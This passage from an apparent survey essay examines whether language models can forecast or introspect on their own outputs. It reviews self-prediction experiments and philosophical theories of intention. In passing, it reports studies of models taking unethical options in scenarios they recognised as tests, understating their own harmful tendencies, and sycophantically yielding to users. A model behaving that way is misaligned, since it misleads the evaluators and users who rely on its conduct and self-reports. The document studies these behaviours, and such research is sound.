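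Other critics doubt that the step is an inference at all. In *Eyes Directed Outwards*, Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) argue that, in the version for belief, it would be irrational to accept the conclusion on the basis of the premise. Byrne could say instead that the mind makes the step automatically, but he would then probably need a special mechanism for self-knowledge, which his theory was meant to avoid. Baker makes a similar objection about intention in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*. These problems for a theory of how people know their own minds would matter less for a language model, where an automatic step would be good enough if it reliably led to true conclusions.

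To use the schema reliably, a model would need to have intentions that lead it to believe it will act, and to distinguish such beliefs from predictions based on evidence. A model that forecasts its answers from records of its past behaviour, or from what it has learned about AI systems in general, is like the runner thinking about his shoes. A model whose forecast has no good basis is more like the person who fears she will fall. Either model might still output "I intend to pick A" after "I will pick A", because the two sentences often occur together in human writing. In that case, "I intend to pick A" would provide no more information about the model's aims than "I will pick A".

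Byrne also stresses that the schema works only in one's own case. If André is about to step on an ant, he is very unlikely to intend it. A researcher who infers "the model intends to pick A" from "the model will pick A" is applying the schema to something other than herself, so it doesn't support her conclusion, even if Byrne is right about how people know their own intentions.

### Goals as a kind of prediction

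*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 forum post, applies to language models the idea that intentions are predictions. According to the post, language models aim to predict accurately and seek no further reward, and their actions and goals are special kinds of belief.

The post's main illustration is a set of tests in which researchers at Google DeepMind gave the model Gemini 3.1 Pro chances to behave unethically. By the post's reading of the data, the model recognised that a scenario was artificial and took the unethical option anyway about 25% of the time. The author suggests that the model continues whatever story best fits the scenario, and argues that if it had stable preferences about outcomes, they would not depend on the setting. But a system whose goal was to do what its testers expected would also behave differently in different settings, so the tests don't show that the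 model is only predicting.

The post defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the system believes it. Written as a formula, a statement *s* about what the system does is an action if

P(*s* | the system believes *s*) > P(*s*).

On one account, a goal is a belief that a system considers probable and whose truth, according to the system, depends on its own actions. For example, a thirsty person has learned that when she believes "I grab that glass of water", she does. "I will be hydrated" is a goal because she expects it and it won't happen unless she takes the glass. "The sun will rise" is not a goal, since it doesn't depend on her. "I will freeze" is not a goal either, because she could bring it about but doesn't expect to.

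The definition gives the right results for these examples, but it also covers things that nobody would call a goal. Suppose a model has to say how many times the letter "s" occurs in "possessiveness" (six). The model has learned that it tends to get such questions wrong, so it expects to give the wrong number, and it does. It considered the error probable, and the error depended on its actions, since it could have declined to answer or used a program to count. The definition therefore counts the error as a goal.

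| Belief | Does the system expect it? | Does it depend on the system's actions? | Is it a goal under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will be hydrated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sun will rise | Yes | No | No |
| I will freeze | No | Yes | No |
| I will miscount the letters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition gives the wrong result if the model was trying to count correctly. One could test this by offering the model a program that counts letters. A model trying to count correctly would use the program, while a model trying to miscount would avoid it or misreport the result. The definition ignores this difference. It has the same problem with the person drinking water, who also expects to leave an empty glass and to need the toilet later. Both results depend on her drinking, but neither is why she drinks.

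The simple definition would also count being hydrated as an action, because "I will be hydrated" becomes more likely when the person believes it. An appendix to the post therefore restricts actions to a smallest set of self-reinforcing beliefs that forms a Markov blanket between the system's other beliefs and whatever moves it, meaning that all information passing between the two goes through that set. In the example, the person's thirst and her hopes of being hydrated affect her arm only through her belief that she will grab the glass. That belief is in the blanket, so grabbing the glass is an action and being hydrated is a consequence.

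Under the narrower definition, the model's action is writing a particular number, say "5", and giving a wrong answer is a consequence of that action. The post defines goals as expected consequences of actions, so the miscount still qualifies as a goal.

The post's discussion of long-term goals contains a more promising idea. The simple definition leaves out any goal that seems unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal, much as the simplest cognitivism leaves out the forgetful man's intention to post his bills. The author suggests that an athlete has a strong bias in favour of the belief "I will win a medal". When that belief conflicts with her beliefs about other things, such as what she will eat and how often she will train, she gives up those other beliefs. A model that expects to miscount would probably give up that expectation if it were given a counting program, rather than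 stop using the program. This version therefore separates the two cases, much as asking whether a system changes its methods to reach the same outcome does. However, the author presents it as a prototype and says that the theory still lacks a full mathematical model.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A language model's forecast can help to bring about what it predicts, because the software adds every token the model produces to the context. Suppose a model writes "I will pick A" and then has to choose between A and B in the same conversation. It computes the probability of A from a text that now includes its own announcement. People who announce a choice usually go on to make it, and the model has learned from what people write, so A will probably become more likely:

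P(A | question and "I will pick A") > P(A | question).

A model that would otherwise pick A half the time might pick it nine times out of ten after forecasting that it will. If it had forecast B instead, it might have picked A only one time in ten. If writing the forecast counts as believing it, then picking A after forecasting A is an action by the post's simple definition.

If a model forecasts that it will pick A and then does, the match wouldn't show that it intended to pick A before it wrote the forecast. A researcher could test this by writing the forecast herself and inserting it into the context as if the model had written it. If the model followed her forecast as readily as its own, the written forecast would be enough to explain the match, without any earlier intention.

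A model's self-fulfilling forecast may also resemble the pessimistic actor's. Writing "I will probably get this wrong" might make a mistake more likely, because the text now reads like the work of someone about to make one. A written plan is a better candidate for an intention. Suppose a model running a company's billing over many steps writes that it will charge for updates from March. It may then use this sentence to work out that it needs a payment system and to reject a contract that promises free updates. The sentence would then do much of what Bratman and Ratoff expect an intention to do.

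In the tests that Binder and colleagues use, a forecast can't help to bring about the act it predicts, because the model forecasts in one context and chooses in another. When it chooses, it has only the original question, so the probability of A is the same whether it forecast A, forecast B or made no forecast. Its activations from the forecast are also gone, so a belief that existed only in them can't affect the choice. This separation makes an accurate forecast informative, but it also keeps the forecast from meeting most cognitivists' requirement that an intention help to bring about the act.

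The model makes the forecast and the choice in separate contexts but with the same weights. If training had stored a belief such as "I pick the profitable option" in those weights, the belief might both produce the forecast and influence the choice, and so could meet the cognitivist's requirement. An accurate forecast wouldn't show whether this had happened, because a model could also base its forecast on a stored fact about its behaviour that it didn't use to choose. To find out, researchers would have to alter the stored belief and see whether the choice changed.

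A person can also lose an intention before she acts on it. Ratoff describes a busy traveller who decides to book flights home for Christmas and then forgets. Her earlier decision sets off some festive thoughts, which lead her to reconsider the trip, decide again and book. She did intend to book the flights the first time, although that intention led to the booking only indirectly. A model might similarly have an intention while it makes a forecast and lose it when the context ends. But its later choice would be no evidence of that intention, because the model would have chosen the same way if nobody had asked it for a forecast.

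## How accurately language models predict their own outputs

The first premise of the four-step argument is that a model's predictions match its outputs more often than always guessing its most common answer would. Binder and colleagues ran the original test in October 2024 on three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and one from Meta (Llama 3.1 70B, here Llama 70B). Newer models have superseded all four, but researchers still build on the test's design.

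### Training models to forecast themselves

Binder and colleagues took their prompts from twelve datasets. They used six for training, in which a model had to finish sentences from Wikipedia, continue lists of countries or colours, answer science questions, or make decisions that could bring wealth or power. They kept the other six for testing. These contained lines from stories, lists of animals or English words, exam questions, and choices about short-term gain and self-preservation.

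The researchers recorded how each model answered the training prompts and worked out properties of the answers. Then they fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with its correct answer. For example, a model that continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" learns to answer "o" when asked for the second character of the response it would give. The test asks the same kinds of questions about new material, so the model might have to give the second character of the animal it would add to a list of animals.

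Training raised average accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Before training, only GPT-4o did better than guessing the most common answer, and only barely. Untrained models did better in an earlier test. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Laine and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus predicted their own outputs "somewhat well".

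Some of the improvement probably came from the models learning to answer the questions instead of refusing. Before training, the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong prediction. GPT-4o then correctly predicted whether its number would be even or odd only 40.4% of the time, which is worse than chance, most likely because of refusals.

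Binder and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other models' answers. GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B's outputs correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own 48.5% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's outputs correctly 36.6% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted its own 49.4% of the time. More training didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples. The exception was GPT-3.5, which predicted its own outputs only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than other models did. Researchers disagree about what a model's advantage in predicting itself means, but the premise that models predict their own outputs accurately doesn't depend on it.

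### Accuracy by type of question

An average of 49.4% combines very different questions. The table gives the accuracy of two models on the held-out datasets, before and after training.

| Property of the output | Does it bear on goals? | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a described stance, such as favouring short-term gain | Yes | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
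| Is one of a given set of options | No | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |
| Starts with a vowel | No | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Is even or odd | No | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| First word | No | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Second character | No | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Third word | No | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Only the first row concerns something a person might have as a goal. One of its test prompts is about whether to boost this quarter's profits by cutting corners on quality, and another is about whether to get to safety in a disaster or stay and help others. The models had trained on questions about wealth and power, so they had to apply what they had learned to a different kind of choice.

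GPT-4o scored 86.8% on these questions and 49.8% on second characters, but questions about stance are easier to guess. They have two possible answers, so random guessing gets half of them right, whereas the second character could be almost any letter. Always guessing the most common answer might do far better than that if GPT-4o nearly always takes the same side. Binder and colleagues mark this baseline for each property on a chart but don't give the figures. A high percentage on two-way questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which of its answers will be the exceptions. Two further experiments are more informative.

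### Forecasting how answers vary

At temperature 1, a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it will also say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% when asked what the second character of its answer would be.

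To measure calibration, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 forecasts and 20 actual outputs for each of 1,000 held-out prompts. They grouped the results by how probable each property was in the actual outputs, then averaged the gap between the actual and forecast percentages. A perfectly calibrated model would have a gap of zero.

The training examples contained only the models' answers at temperature 0, so they carried no information about how often a model gives any other answer. Training still reduced Llama 70B's average gap on second characters from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while GPT-4o, trained on the same Llama answers, had a gap of 21.3. Llama's forecasts therefore matched the spread of its answers better than the training examples alone would explain.

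Training made GPT-4o's predictions of its own stance, the one property that bears on goals, well calibrated, but did not improve Llama's. GPT-4o's gap fell from 45.6 points to 6.9, while Llama, trained to predict GPT-4o, had a gap of 42.4. Llama's gap when predicting its own stance was 24.8 points before training and 25.3 after, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's stance better, with a gap of 19.5.

Binder and colleagues also report good calibration for a model's second and third most likely answers. When GPT-4o predicted the second character of its output, its calibration gap was 22.1 points for its most likely answer but only 4.5 for the next. The smaller gap is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the gap will be small for any answer that a model seldom gives and seldom predicts.

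### Forecasts after a change in behaviour

If a model's forecasts depend on how it actually behaves, they should change when its behaviour does. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered many prompts. The new training data contained no hypothetical questions, so it didn't show GPT-4o what its new forecasts should be.

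They then looked at held-out prompts that the model now answered differently. Its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. On questions about stance, they matched the new behaviour 76.0% of the time and the old 24.0%. These questions have only two answers and the model had switched from one to the other, so every forecast matched either the old answer or the new one, and random guessing would have matched the new answer 50% of the time. GPT-4 matched its new stance 92.4% of the time, and Llama 70B 61.3%.

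A model could score well here without forecasting well. If the new training made it more cautious in general, nearly all the changed answers would be more cautious, and always forecasting "cautious" would usually be right. Binder and colleagues allowed for this by selecting prompts so that guessing the most common answer would do equally well before and after the change. On these prompts, GPT-4o's score on stance fell to 69.4%, still well above half. This is the best evidence in their experiments that a model can forecast something relevant to goals.

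However, models began to lose their ability to predict their own outputs when Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers. Early tests suggested that mixing some self-prediction examples into the fine-tuning data would reduce this decline.

### Where the forecasts fail

Models become much less accurate when predicting later words in their output. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response more than 60% of the time, but the second word only 15% of the time and the third less than 9%. Always guessing the most common third word would have been at least as accurate.

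Models also failed when the answer depended on a long output. Binder and colleagues asked them to name the main character of a story they would write, to say whether they would review a film positively or negatively, and to estimate how many words they would use. Most models did no better than guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model cannot compute that much text internally before it replies, which fits their proposal that models predict their outputs by simulating themselves.

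The film review is the most informative of these failures because the model only has to say "positive" or "negative", an answer as simple as one about stance. The prediction is difficult because sentiment is a property of the whole review. Many goals would be like this. If a model were trying to talk a customer out of cancelling a subscription, its aim would be apparent from the whole letter, and probably not from the first word.

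Binder and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked models whether they would change an answer if the user replied "Are you sure?". After training on this question, Llama 70B predicted its own response correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% it would have scored by always guessing the most common response. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's past responses, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Llama was therefore no better than another model at predicting whether it would give in to users, which is among the tested behaviours that developers would most like to know about in advance.

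General training in self-prediction also did not help a model answer other questions about itself. Binder and colleagues asked the GPT-4o trained to predict itself whether a user's opinion would sway it, whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" and whether its answer to an exam question would be correct. They put the same questions to the original GPT-4o and to a control model that had similar training without predictions about itself. All three models scored between 47% and 55% on every question, and the model trained to predict itself did not do significantly better than the others.

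The results were similar on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48 overall, and the control model scored 0.49. The self-trained model improved clearly on only one task, from 0.26 to 0.41. That task resembled its training, since the model had to predict which tokens it would output. GPT-4o had learned to answer a particular kind of question about short outputs.

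### Newer models without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested released models without fine-tuning them. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. The models tested included Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3 235B, and the models' average scores ranged from 56% to 67%.

Only two of the tasks behind these averages involve forecasts, so the averages don't measure self-prediction. In another task, the model sees a text it wrote and has to pick the prompt that produced it from among several paraphrases. In the last, it writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word. Most models scored above 90% on the clue task, which raises their averages even though the task doesn't test whether they can forecast their outputs.

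In one of the two forecasting tasks, the model predicts a particular word near the start of its own response to a creative-writing request. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. More recent models were not reliably better. For example, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 42.6%, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56.0%.

GPT-4o scored 55.8% without special training, which seems far better than its results in 2024, but the difference may come from the test and not from any improvement in forecasting. The two experiments used different prompts, and perhaps different word positions. Naphade and colleagues describe the task as covering the first to the tenth word, while their appendix mentions only the first three. Their table of scores also has no guessing baseline, which matters because stories often begin with the same few words.

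### Forecasting a reasoned choice

The other forecasting task is more relevant to goals. Naphade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options. A dilemma might set loyalty to a friend against telling the truth, or mercy against following the rules. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged every dilemma, and the researchers kept the 196 on which the models disagreed most.

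The model answers each dilemma in three ways. First, it reasons step by step and then gives a probability for each option. Second, without reasoning, it predicts the probabilities it would give after reasoning. Third, it gives its immediate probabilities, also without reasoning. If the model can predict its reasoned answer, its prediction should be closer to that answer than its immediate probabilities are.

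Naphade and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For reasoned probabilities *p* and forecast probabilities *q*, it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p*(A) ln[*p*(A)/*q*(A)] + *p*(B) ln[*p*(B)/*q*(B)].

Suppose the model forecasts a 70% probability for option A, gives it 50% when answering without reasoning, and gives it 80% after reasoning. The forecast's divergence from the final answer is about 0.03, much smaller than the divergence of about 0.19 for the answer without reasoning.

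For OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the forecasts were on average much closer to the reasoned choices than the gut answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour without working through it. They also report that, across the benchmark, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

The result for GPT 5.2 may only reflect a shift towards 50% when the model is asked for a forecast. The formula penalises misplaced confidence heavily, so more hesitant forecasts could score better than gut answers even if they contained no information about which way the model would decide. For example, if the model's reasoned probability for A is 60% and its gut answer is 95%, the gut answer's divergence is about 0.56, while a forecast of 50% has a divergence of only 0.02. Comparing the forecasts with a flat 50% for every dilemma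 would help test this explanation.

Naphade and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference inside a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. They examined its attention, which determines how much the computation at one token position draws on other positions. When the prompt asked for a forecast, attention in one late layer was spread more widely over the text of the dilemma. Transferring this attention pattern to the gut run accounted for 23.9% of the shift in the answer. They conjecture that the wider spread leads to a broader and more careful analysis, as written reasoning would. If they are right, the forecast may come from a more thorough analysis of the dilemma, and need not draw on a decision the model has already made.

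### Forecasting harmful behaviour

Word positions and two-way dilemmas are far from the behaviour that matters in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast behaviour closer to this, including misusing a tool and lying under pressure. When the models saw the exact test questions, their forecasts correlated only weakly with their behaviour, at 0.24. The forecasts therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in behaviour (0.24 squared).

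More capable models were not detectably better at predicting themselves in particular. Any improvement was consistent with a better general theory of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves, compared with when they were asked the same question about a generic agent. Someone who asked a model about its own harmful tendencies would therefore tend to get too favourable an answer, even if the model correctly ranked situations from safer to more dangerous.

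Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow forecasts but helped little with others. The training also changed the behaviour that the model was supposed to predict. Binder and colleagues had noticed a slight change of this kind in their own models, and they scored each trained model's predictions against its behaviour after training. This is a fair test, but the forecasts describe the trained model, so a developer could not assume that they applied to the original.

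A model's explanations of its behaviour may be more useful than its one-word forecasts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which other models predicted a model's behaviour with or without that model's explanation of itself. The explanations made the predictions more accurate, and they helped more than explanations written by a different model, even a stronger one. This suggests that a model can provide information about its behaviour that it fails to use in a one-word forecast. But the paper cautions that better predictions alone do not confirm that the explanations state the model's actual reasons.

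## Whether the accuracy depends on information only the model has

Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, after both models had trained on the same records of Llama's answers. Binder and colleagues count this as evidence for the access premise. They reason that GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, could have learned anything from the records that Llama learned, so Llama must have used something the records don't contain.

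Their definition of introspection follows the same logic. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. A model that correctly outputs "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" doesn't qualify, because its training data or prompt probably contained the name. A model that correctly reports being bad at three-digit multiplication might qualify, unless its training data included many corrections of its answers, since another model could have reached the same conclusion from those. The definition excludes knowledge available from the training data or the prompt, but it doesn't specify how the model arrives at the fact.

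The experiment only approximates this definition. GPT-4o had examples of Llama's answers but not Llama's pre-training text, and Binder and colleagues assume that the examples are about as useful as that text. They may be less useful, because a model's choice of the next animal in a list probably depends a good deal on the text it was pre-trained on.

### Advantages that need no look inward

Suppose a prompt lists some animals, and Llama would add "bear" where GPT-4o would add "cat". Both models must predict the second character of Llama's answer. The easiest method for either model is to work out which animal it would add and take its second letter. This gives Llama the correct answer, "e", but gives GPT-4o "a". To do better, GPT-4o has to reconstruct Llama's answer from the training records instead of using its own.

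If the two models' answers share a second character on 30% of prompts, this method makes Llama right every time and GPT-4o right 30% of the time. But both models use the same method, and neither examines its own states any more than a person does when she names an animal. The test's wording may also have made the task harder for GPT-4o, because the questions addressed it as "you" even though the correct answers were Llama's.

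A woman with an identical twin can often say what her twin would order in a restaurant by thinking about what she would order herself. She can do this because they are alike, without any access to her twin's mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, base an objection to cross-prediction on this kind of resemblance. The more alike two models are, the better one's answers predict the other's, and a model is most like itself. We should therefore expect models to predict themselves best even if they have no special access to themselves. A model's advantage in predicting itself is evidence of such access only if it is larger than similarity alone would produce.

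Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, without fine-tuning any of them. Each test item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's preference between the two in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

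For the prompted measure, they asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own direct preferences and with every other model's.

If a model has access to its own probabilities, its prompted answers should match them better than they match any other model's, even a near-copy's. The set included some near-copies, which differed only in the random numbers that their training started from. The analysis amounts to fitting

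correlation(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B),

where same(A, B) is 1 if A and B are one model and 0 if they are not. If *b* is positive, prompted answers are more informative about models that are more alike. Privileged access would show up as a positive *c*.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers correlated more closely with the probabilities of models similar to it, but its answers matched its own probabilities no better than a near-copy's. They found the same in a second experiment, in which the models chose the better next word. The models picked the grammatical sentence well above chance, so confusion about the questions can't explain this. But the preferences a model stated when prompted agreed only weakly with those measured directly from its probabilities, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

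This result is limited evidence about self-prediction, because "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English. A model with access to its own probabilities would have no particular reason to use them to answer it. Binder and colleagues asked explicitly about the model's own output, but their test also needs to control for similarity between models. The outside models they used were quite different from the ones being predicted, so the results don't show whether a near-copy of Llama, trained on the same records, would have closed the 17-point gap.

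After further fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's answers, its forecasts tended to follow the new answers. This result also doesn't settle whether the accuracy depends on information only the model has. Binder and colleagues argue that another model with the same training would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts. That is plausible for an unrelated model, but a near-copy might well change in the same way. And if GPT-4o forecasts by simulating itself, its forecasts will automatically follow any change in its answers.

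### Self-modelling and introspection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who wrote *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions. He prefers not to call this introspection, a word he reserves for access to internal states. Binder and colleagues tested knowledge of facts of the form "given this prompt, I would answer that", which he suggests calling self-modelling or self-simulation. His reading is compatible with the similarity objection, because a near-copy of Llama would share most of Llama's abstractions. Llama's access to them would therefore be privileged only in comparison with models that differ enough from it.

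A model can also answer questions about itself through a mechanism that doesn't examine the states in question. Lindsey cites earlier research on how one model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The mechanism that recognized familiar names appeared to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about the person. Such a model could correctly answer that it knows who someone is without checking what it has retrieved.

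Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The influence must not pass through text that the model has already written. The model must also register the state internally before putting it into words. To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because that word is now the most probable. The answer is accurate and the stimulation caused it, but the model did not register its state before producing the word.

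An accurate forecast could meet the first three criteria and still fail the fourth. If the model computes "bear" and then reports its second letter, "e", the report depends on an internal computation, but the model need not have registered anything like "this is what I would say". Lindsey admits that his experiments offer only indirect evidence on the fourth criterion.

### Three tests from 2026

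The February experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, mentioned earlier, used a model's explanations to help other models predict it. The model judged, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and the others predicted how it would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

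gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, or 30%. The researchers tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
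|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences are consistent but small. An explanation from an unrelated model gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the rest may come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which the other model hadn't seen. However, the Gemma models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage.

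Similarity could account for the rest, because the researchers chose explainers from other families, which were relatively unlike the model being explained. For example, a model that relies heavily on age to make a diagnosis will tend to mention age, while another model may reach the same diagnosis from blood pressure and say so. The other models also hadn't trained on records of the first model's judgements, so they had less information about it than the outsiders had in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

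In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (April 2026) looked for privileged information inside models without asking the models to report on themselves. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the question alone. One probe read that model's own activations, and others read the activations of other models processing the same question. They used three models with seven to nine billion weights, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

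On the full sets of questions, reading the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Gemma was a partial exception, but probes on its activations were also usually the best outside predictors of the other models, which suggests that its activations are more informative in general. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so information about one model's success usually applied to the other too.

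They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own activations did better for factual questions but not for maths. The researchers measured the chance that a probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing. When they added a fourth model with 32 billion weights, the advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 on two of the factual sets, and less consistent on the third. It grew in the later layers, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has recalled the fact.

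This way of selecting questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If it has learned to detect signs of the other model's success, those signs now lead it to wrong predictions, because the other model succeeds exactly where the first one fails. This effect still requires activations to contain something specific to each model, but the size of the gap between the probes is hard to interpret. The probes also show only that the information is present. Privileged access requires the model to be able to use it, and nobody asked the models whether they would answer correctly.

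The closest repetition of Binder and colleagues' design is Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They used an AI system to find odd behaviour in a model's responses and edit the prompts until it was clear what the behaviour depended on. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a piece of code called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed max and min to a and b, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers then asked models yes-or-no questions about whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

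They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have about eight billion weights each, to answer such questions about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples each time. On roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new questions about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had no special training and only read the conversation.

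### What explains the conflicting results

The table covers the 2026 tests and the two earlier experiments.

| Test | What had to be predicted | Outsider | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short outputs | A different model, trained on the same records | 17 points for Llama 70B over GPT-4o |
| Song and colleagues | Probabilities of sentences and words | Other models, including near-copies | None beyond similarity |
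| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Judgements of slightly altered cases | Explanations by unrelated models | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether an answer would be correct | Probes on other models' activations | Small for facts when models disagree, none for maths |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change behaviour | A different model, trained on the same records | None |

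Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Song and colleagues found no privileged access in models with up to 405 billion weights, while Ashuach and colleagues found some in models with 7 billion. Karvonen and colleagues also note that Li and colleagues found privileged access in the same two 8B models, on the narrower question of whether removing a hint from the prompt would change an answer. A larger model might still have done better on Karvonen and colleagues' questions. They trained one with 397 billion weights to predict itself, but didn't compare it with another model trained on the same data.

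The use of fine-tuning also doesn't distinguish the positive results from the negative ones, though the amount might matter. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that both models first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and that any advantage from private information appears only after that. With questions as varied as theirs, 23,944 examples may not have been enough. They also suggest that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage in predicting the influence of hints.

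The task and the choice of outsider together explain more. A model seems to have an advantage when its answer depends on peculiarities that the outsider doesn't share and can't work out from the evidence it has, such as which animal the model adds to a list or which trivia it remembers. By contrast, the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself, and any capable reader may be able to find the cause of a coding error in the conversation. Song and colleagues' models disagreed about many of the sentences, but each model's near-copies presumably shared most of its peculiarities.

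If this explanation is right, a model will be better than an outsider at predicting its own stance on money only if that stance is unusual in ways its record doesn't reveal. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a clear advantage in forecasting how its own stance would vary, but Llama had none.

### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, published in May 2026 by three researchers at New York University, sets two conditions for an experiment to demonstrate introspection in a strong sense. The task must require privileged access, so that the model can't succeed by using cues in the input. It must also require second-order computation, so that the model's report comes from a representation of its own states.

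Some experiments don't meet the access condition even though the correct answers come from a model's activations. In one experiment that the paper re-examines, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced, showed the model examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The sentences described actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. Models did well, but the groups matched whether the action was wrong, which anyone can judge by reading the sentence. When the New York researchers shuffled the labels before working out the groups, accuracy fell to about what a model would get by always guessing the more common label.

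The temperature report discussed earlier has a similar problem. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. The paper therefore tested models on a task in which the text contained no clues. Models repeated one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score that depended on their activations, without knowing how researchers calculated it. The effects were small and varied between models and datasets. The task tests control over internal states, which is probably harder than reporting them.

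Even if a model meets the condition on access, it may not be performing second-order computation, because everything a language model does uses its internal states. When it judges whether a film review is positive, it uses a property represented in its activations, but nobody takes this to show that it is introspecting on its representation of the review. *Can LLMs Introspect?* compares the difference between using an internal state and introspecting on it to a difference between two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that computes "bear" and reports its second letter, "e", has used an internal state as an ordinary program does. The paper accepts that this kind of self-simulation can meet the condition on access, but not that it involves a second-order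 representation.

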